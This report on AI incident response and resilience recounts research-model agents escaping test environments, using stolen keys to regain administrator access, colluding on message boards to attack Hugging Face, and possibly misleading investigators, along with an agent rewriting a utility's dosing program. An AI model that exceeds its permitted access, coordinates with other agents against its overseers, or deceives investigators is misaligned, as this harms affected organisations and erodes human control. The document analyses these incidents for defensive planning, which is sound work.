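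The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described other agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer might have shared fewer of the attackers' weaknesses.

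OpenAI also limited the inquiry. The investigators could not assess its safeguards or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They noted that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A company can't keep every service closed for that long, so it may have to restart some before it fully understands what happened.

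### Restoring a clean system

An intruder can regain access using stolen keys or code that responders fail to remove. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then began fully rebuilding the affected computers, database and storage. Hugging Face had already rebuilt the machines involved in the attack, about a third of its infrastructure according to SANS, and replaced the passwords and keys that the agents had taken.

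A clean copy has to be older than the first intrusion, which may have happened long before the first alarm. OpenAI's earliest confirmed case of an agent writing an unauthorised file to the internal service was on 20 April, more than two months before the alert on 27 June, so a backup from May might have contained agents' files. If an organisation can't find the date of the first intrusion, it is safer to reinstall the software from the supplier and copy across only the data it has checked.

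The water utility whose agent rewrote a dosing program should compare the program with the version that engineers last approved, then run it on a test copy of the plant before restoring it. Staff may have to operate the plant by hand in the meantime.

### Pausing and restarting training

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. It had fixed the known weaknesses, but agents reached the internet again within about a day. They still had a reason to look for a route, because the tests still included apparently impossible tasks and gave agents a long time to work on them.

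OpenAI was more cautious after the Hugging Face attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Each kind of work can restart only with environment and network limits, monitoring and review. Lower-risk cyber tests aren't approved automatically. These conditions are better than a fixed waiting period, because time alone doesn't make a model or its test environment safer.

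Later pauses covered more models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

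In September OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

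That condition leaves the judgement to OpenAI, which loses money and time while it waits. A stricter condition would name the test the new safeguards must pass and require someone outside the company to confirm the result. For example, the company could replay the September incident 300 times with variations and require the controls to block the agent every time. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, passing would support a failure rate below about 1% for incidents of that kind.

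### Many copies of one model

The Hugging Face attack shows how a common-cause failure can spread through copies of the same model. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but believed it would help the group.

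Using some of these agents to check the others would probably have helped little, because they had the same training, read the same messages, and in many cases faced the same kind of impossible task. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that earlier versions had earned high scores by exploring their surroundings and using tools they were not meant to have.

A correction to a shared model can reach every copy too. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If 90% of the 533 agents would otherwise have attacked, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about five attackers. One may be enough to cause a breach, so the developer would still need isolation that works when an agent tries to get out.

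The developers' test environments also had a common weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running cybersecurity tests when agents reached real organisations. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. The weakness arises partly because developers remove safeguards for cybersecurity tests, so the agent has the fewest restrictions when it is looking hardest for vulnerabilities. Two companies that test this way can have the same kind of accident even if they share no software.

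### Duties to report

AI laws now require developers to report some incidents, but the deadlines and definitions differ.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Now |
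| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

In July, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These systems include AI that helps control essential infrastructure, so the delay affects utilities and hospitals, where a fast report could matter most.

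California's definition leaves out many of the incidents described here. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better, although it is less clear how the code applies to a research model that was never released.

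These reports also go to a regulator, which may be in a different country from the victim. Regulators in California and the EU might not have told Canberra. Requiring developers to notify the affected organisation directly would fill this gap. The deadline could start when the developer has good reason to suspect its agent, even without proof.

Schneier argues that if the model that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the attack would have caused an international crisis. For a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. A government that had to respond during such a week might mistake a failed test for a deliberate attack.

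The United States and China have begun to prepare for this. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, and the two governments planned a further exchange by November. Such a channel could help only if the government using it knew about the incident. If a developer took as long as OpenAI did to discover the Medicare breach, its government would have nothing to report for at least six weeks. The other government might also doubt that the incident was an accident, so the developer would need to provide records that the other side could check.

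### When the system is hard to switch off

OpenAI could shut down the research model because it controlled the computers the model ran on and few people used it. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a warning and release a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 95% deleted it on request, 500 copies would remain, and attackers would be among those least likely to delete theirs.

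Responders then have to cut off the attacker's computers and protect the targets. A cloud company can close the account that rents the machines, an internet provider can block the addresses that send commands, and possible victims can replace stolen passwords and fix the flaw. None of them needs the developer's permission, but each has to know what to look for, so responders need to share those details quickly.

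A fault found in a model at one customer may be present at all of them, but if the developer switches the model off, every hospital or utility that depends on it loses the service at once. GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced safeguards when it took part in the Hugging Face attack. The released version stayed available to customers, which avoided an outage but meant relying on the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

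A developer can sometimes remove a dangerous ability without stopping the whole service. OpenAI's September pause, for example, covered tool use. A water utility could keep a model that explains sensor readings but withdraw its permission to send commands. This would not help if the explanations were wrong. Going back to an earlier version may not help either, because the two models that attacked Hugging Face shared some behaviour.

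Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 600 scans a day, of which 12 are urgent, and the developer finds that it sometimes misses tumours. Hospital staff can read 200 scans a day. If the developer stops the system, staff can still read every urgent scan, but they will fall behind by 400 routine ones a day and have 2,000 patients waiting after five days.

The hospital could instead keep the system running for routine scans, have staff read the urgent ones and use any remaining staff time to check the routine scans where a missed tumour would do most harm. Whether this is safer depends on how often the system fails and how long a repair will take. The developer can better estimate both, but the hospital knows how a delay would affect its patients. Their contract should therefore state who can order a shutdown, how much notice the hospital gets and which faults are serious enough for the developer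 to shut the system down without notice.

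## Testing the defences and deciding what to pay for

A hospital's contract can specify who may switch off its AI system, but the hospital can find out whether it can manage without the system only by testing. Testing each safeguard separately can miss weaknesses that several safeguards share, and people may still fail to pass on a warning. Testing all the layers together shows which ones prevent harm, which helps an organisation or government decide what to pay for.

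### Removing one layer at a time

The water utility could test its AI monitor, engineer and pump limit together by writing 1,000 faulty dosing programs, running them through a test copy of the plant, and repeating the run with some layers switched off. Suppose, as before, that each layer misses 10% of faults and that the monitor and the engineer rely on the same test report.

| Layers switched on | Faulty programs that get through, out of 1,000 |
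|---|---|
| All three | About 5 |
| Engineer and pump limit | 10 |
| Monitor and pump limit | 10 |
| Monitor and engineer | About 53 |
| Pump limit only | 100 |

The pump limit is the most valuable layer, since ten times as many faults get through without it. Removing either the monitor or the engineer lets through only about five more faults, but removing both lets through 95 more. So if the utility drops one of them to save money, it has to repeat the test before it cuts anything else.

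The utility should use the same faults in every run, because otherwise the difference between five and ten could easily be due to chance. It also needs different engineers for each run, because those who have seen the faults before will recognise them. Another method needs fewer runs: every layer judges every program, including those that another layer has stopped, and the utility then calculates the result for any combination of layers. This works only if the layers don't influence one another. An engineer who can see that the monitor approved a program may read it less carefully, and verdicts collected separately would not show that effect.

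### Timing the whole response

The utility can also use a planted failure to time how long staff take to detect the fault, contain it and restore normal service, and compare those times with what the plant can tolerate. Suppose staff in a drill take three hours to detect a fault, 20 minutes to shut down dosing and another 30 hours to restore the works. If stored water lasts 24 hours after the shutdown, households go without water for six hours. Faster detection would reduce the amount of badly dosed water leaving the works, but only quicker restoration or more storage would close the six-hour gap.

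SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, is trying to shorten one of these times. Its *building a three day early warning* announces a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to three. SecureBio will also test whether its laboratory methods systematically miss any class of virus, and pay outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. If infections double every three days, a result that arrives 11 days sooner comes when about one-thirteenth as many people are infected. SecureBio has a year to show that it can reach three days. That period ends when the result is ready, so a full test would also have to measure how long officials take to respond.

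### Rehearsing with the people who would decide

A tabletop exercise tests decisions instead of equipment. Participants hear about an invented crisis and say what they would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers.

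In the first stage of the crisis, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials could at least put pressure on its developer. They lost that option in the second stage, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety limits.

Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed essential services were, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. They also depended on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against a company they had funded meant admitting a mistake. The participants' priorities included thresholds agreed in advance, reviews of national cyberdefences and independent experts who could evaluate a model.

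These findings are useful because they concern problems officials can fix before a crisis. But the exercises did not test whether any technical defence works, and officials who know a crisis is fictional may act more boldly than they would in a real one.

The United States has run similar exercises. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. In the four-hour session in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts practised sharing information about an attack on a system that used AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a series of exercises about AI and biological threats, and proposes better disease surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

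Exercises are worth little if nobody acts on the results. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it produced 22 lessons. The National Audit Office later reported that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020, when COVID-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in the UK. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service found that the US government has no formal system for tracking lessons across its national exercises. Each lesson needs a named owner and a deadline, and the organisers should then repeat the part of the exercise that went wrong.

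### The evidence gap

Most resilience measures have been tested even less against AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most measures work in an AI context. Research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests such measures can reduce harm, but a measure that suits one country may not suit another with a different language or income level.

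The gap will be hard to close because the worst harms are rare. Suppose 30 countries adopt a measure that halves a 1% yearly risk of disaster and 30 similar countries do not. Over ten years, researchers would expect three disasters in the unprotected group and one or two in the protected group, which is too small a difference to show whether the measure works. They have to measure results they can observe more often, such as the share of planted failures that a layer stops, and then argue that those results predict what would happen in a disaster.

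### Measuring how prepared a country is

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to assess a whole country. They observe that the harm a model can do depends on where people use it as well as on its capabilities. Their framework covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and sorts possible indicators into three groups.

| What the framework measures | Meaning | Possible indicators |
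|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Existing conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services; population health |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | How quickly organisations install patches; medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce future risk | Training of cybersecurity staff; DNA synthesis screening |

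Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. Their results suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and its cybersecurity workforce. They did not calculate an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index with useful detail, and some of their data were out of date.

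Nobody has yet shown that a country with better results would suffer less harm. Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators only indicative, and say future work must justify it and determine how much weight to give each one. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents.

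The Global Health Security Index, which the Australian trial used, shows why validation is important. In 2019 it ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness, but both then had high death rates from COVID-19. After adjusting for age and under-reporting, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States remained an exception. Researchers could test the new framework similarly by publishing countries' results now and comparing them with recovery times after the next large software outage.

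Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be. This seems premature before the framework has been validated. A model released with weaker safeguards in a well-prepared country could also help someone attack a poorly prepared country.

### What a second measure is worth

A government deciding how much to spend can start with the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year. A measure that cuts that expected loss by 20% is worth up to $2 billion a year.

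Suppose a second measure would, on its own, also prevent 20% of the original loss. Its value when added to the first depends on how much the two overlap. If it removes 20% of the remaining $8 billion, it is worth $1.6 billion.

| Overlap between the two measures | Yearly value of adding the second |
|---|---|
| It stops only cases that the first misses | $2 billion |
| It works equally well on cases the first stops and cases it misses | $1.6 billion |
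| The first already stops half of the cases it would stop | $1 billion |
| The first already stops all of the cases it would stop | Almost nothing |

If the second measure costs $1.2 billion a year, it is worth buying in the first two rows of the table but not in the others. A government that assessed it alone would estimate its benefit at $2 billion in every row. The test with layers removed helps because it measures the overlap.

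### How uncertain figures change the ranking

Suppose the government can afford only one more measure and has two options that cost the same. The first would remove 20% of the expected loss from the $1 trillion disaster, say an engineered pandemic. The second would halve the losses from a $50 billion infrastructure failure that has a 5% chance of happening each year, saving an expected $1.25 billion a year.

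| Assumption | Value of the pandemic measure | Value of the infrastructure measure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2 billion | $1.25 billion | Pandemic |
| Yearly chance of the pandemic is 0.3% | $0.6 billion | $1.25 billion | Infrastructure |
| Yearly chance of the pandemic is 3% | $6 billion | $1.25 billion | Pandemic |
| Pandemic measure removes only 5% of the loss | $0.5 billion | $1.25 billion | Infrastructure |

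The ranking changes when the yearly chance of the pandemic falls below about 0.6%, so the government only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that level. If it thinks 0.3%, 1% and 3% are equally likely, the average is 1.4% and the pandemic measure is worth about $2.9 billion. Most of that value comes from the 3% estimate, so critics should examine that figure first.

When a measure may not work at all, testing it first can be worth far more than the test costs. Suppose a measure costs $1.2 billion a year and is equally likely to be worth $2 billion a year or nothing. Its expected value is $1 billion a year, so the government should not buy it. But if a $50 million trial could reliably show whether it works, the government would buy it half the time and gain $800 million a year, after paying for the measure, when it did. The trial is therefore worth $400 million on average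 for the first year alone.

Measures that also help against ordinary hazards are safer to pay for. Wastewater sequencing can detect a natural outbreak, and a manual fallback works after a storm. A government could justify part of the cost without agreeing on any estimate of the danger from AI.

### Who is paying

The largest pledge, made in October 2025, is $25 billion for health and AI resilience combined. It comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring that year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion across several areas in 2026.

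OpenAI's nonprofit gave little to resilience in 2025. Its grants that year totalled about $41 million, according to the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Observer reports that $40.5 million went to community organisations.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants grew quickly in 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Not all of this was for resilience. The foundation had announced more than $125 million for health data, for example, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for local non-profits.

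| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledged in October 2025 for "the years ahead" |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | AI resilience | In preparation in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion | Cyberdefence for essential services, in the US first | Announced in September 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £8.5 million | Seed grants for research on making society safer from AI | Announced in May 2024 |
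| The Alignment Project, which the UK institute created | More than £27 million | Research on making AI systems behave as intended | Total support in February 2026 |

The $130 million figure comes from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he includes model safety and the effects of AI on young people in the programme, so not all of the money is for withstanding shocks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the company's support as AI tools, training and technical help, so some of it may come as services rather than cash.

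The British seed grants were small. The first round offered up to £200,000 a project from a budget of £4 million. The Alignment Project is larger, but it pays for research on the models themselves.

Spending on AI itself is far higher. Stanford University's AI Index counted about $252 billion of corporate investment worldwide in 2024. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI alone was on track to burn $45 billion in cash that year, or about $123 million a day. The foundation's $130 million for resilience would cover just over one day of that. The comparison leaves out most spending on stockpiles, hospitals and spare power lines, which governments and utilities would need even without AI.

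### Why companies spend too little

Like backup equipment, most resilience measures mainly benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose a utility faces a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $10 million and its customers $190 million. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $1 million a year on average, but only $50,000 of that goes to the utility. If the safeguard costs $300,000 a year, the utility loses money by buying it, although the utility and its customers together would gain.

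The largest losses also exceed what a company can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, its owners can lose at most $100 billion. A measure that cuts the annual risk of such a disaster from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $2 billion a year to society but at most $200 million a year to the owners.

One company's safety may also depend on what others do. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal gave the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but accepts unchecked bags from other airlines. The less the others screen, the less protection an airline gets for its money, so each may wait for the rest to act first. A DNA supplier faces a similar problem, since its staff could still fall ill in a pandemic that began with a rival's unscreened order.

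Some useful work has no natural buyer. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes scientific datasets that no single institution has enough reason or money to fund. Trials that show whether a resilience measure works have the same problem, because everyone can use the results. Governments can pay for such work directly, require safeguards by law, or make companies liable for more of the harm they cause. Charities can also fund it, but a charity whose wealth depends on an AI company's shares has a conflict of interest when it funds people who assess that company. SecureBio, which has a grant from such a charity and also evaluates OpenAI's models, says that a separate team with its own budget does the evaluations and that the grant places no limits on what it publishes.

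### Whether attack or defence gains more from AI

How much resilience can achieve depends partly on whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more, the extra investment may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders have not fixed.

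| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | About 10 |
| 50% | 25 | About 38 |
| 90% | 9 | About 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The danger depends on repairs as much as on AI. As the tools improve, it rises at first, then almost disappears if defenders fix everything they find, but stays high if they fix only half.

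Repair is often harder outside software. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) pointed out that a software company can usually patch a flaw, but society has no equally quick remedy for some other weaknesses. Nobody can quickly patch the human immune system, for example. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises the possibility of a technology that makes mass destruction so easy that ordinary defences would not be enough. Casper and Mindermann say one goal of resilience research is to shift the balance between attack and defence in favour of defence, often by building AI systems that specialise in it.

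### Resilience or prevention

Supporters of resilience argue that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the leading developers do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reason that as training becomes cheaper, more people can build a model with a given ability, and some will release it without safeguards. Restricting models then gives less and less protection, so society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

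Others add that strict limits on who may build AI have drawbacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies and create single points of failure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration and secure software. He prefers defences that don't require everyone to trust one authority.

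Critics worry that these defences will become an excuse for releasing risky models, just as the spare seal became an excuse for launching Challenger. The same dispute arose over climate change. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Roger Pielke and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2007 that treating adaptation as taboo had left people exposed to harm that emissions cuts would come too late to prevent.

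Evidence from other fields suggests that the problem is real but not inevitable. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that the laws made people drive less carefully. But drivers risk their own lives, whereas an AI developer can pass much of the risk to others, so it has more reason to rely on defences that it doesn't run. A regulator could limit this reliance by disregarding untested outside defences when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

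A more fundamental objection is that none of these layers would stop a hostile AI system far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a system would win, though nobody can predict how, just as a beginner can't predict a chess program's moves. They call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies made safe by adding protections over time. Cities survived their fires and could try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt after people lose control of a superhuman system.

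Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts part of this argument. He recommends planning responses for cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly, and investing beforehand to prevent cases where it would be impossible.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the idea that defence would be hopeless. It criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI system kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading system enormous new powers but hardly improves everyone else's defences, even though other people would have advanced AI too. His objection works only if the defenders' systems don't share the attacker's aims. In the scenario, the leading American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate, which would be a common-cause failure on a global scale.

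The two sides sometimes want the same policies. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that if stronger measures proved necessary, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.
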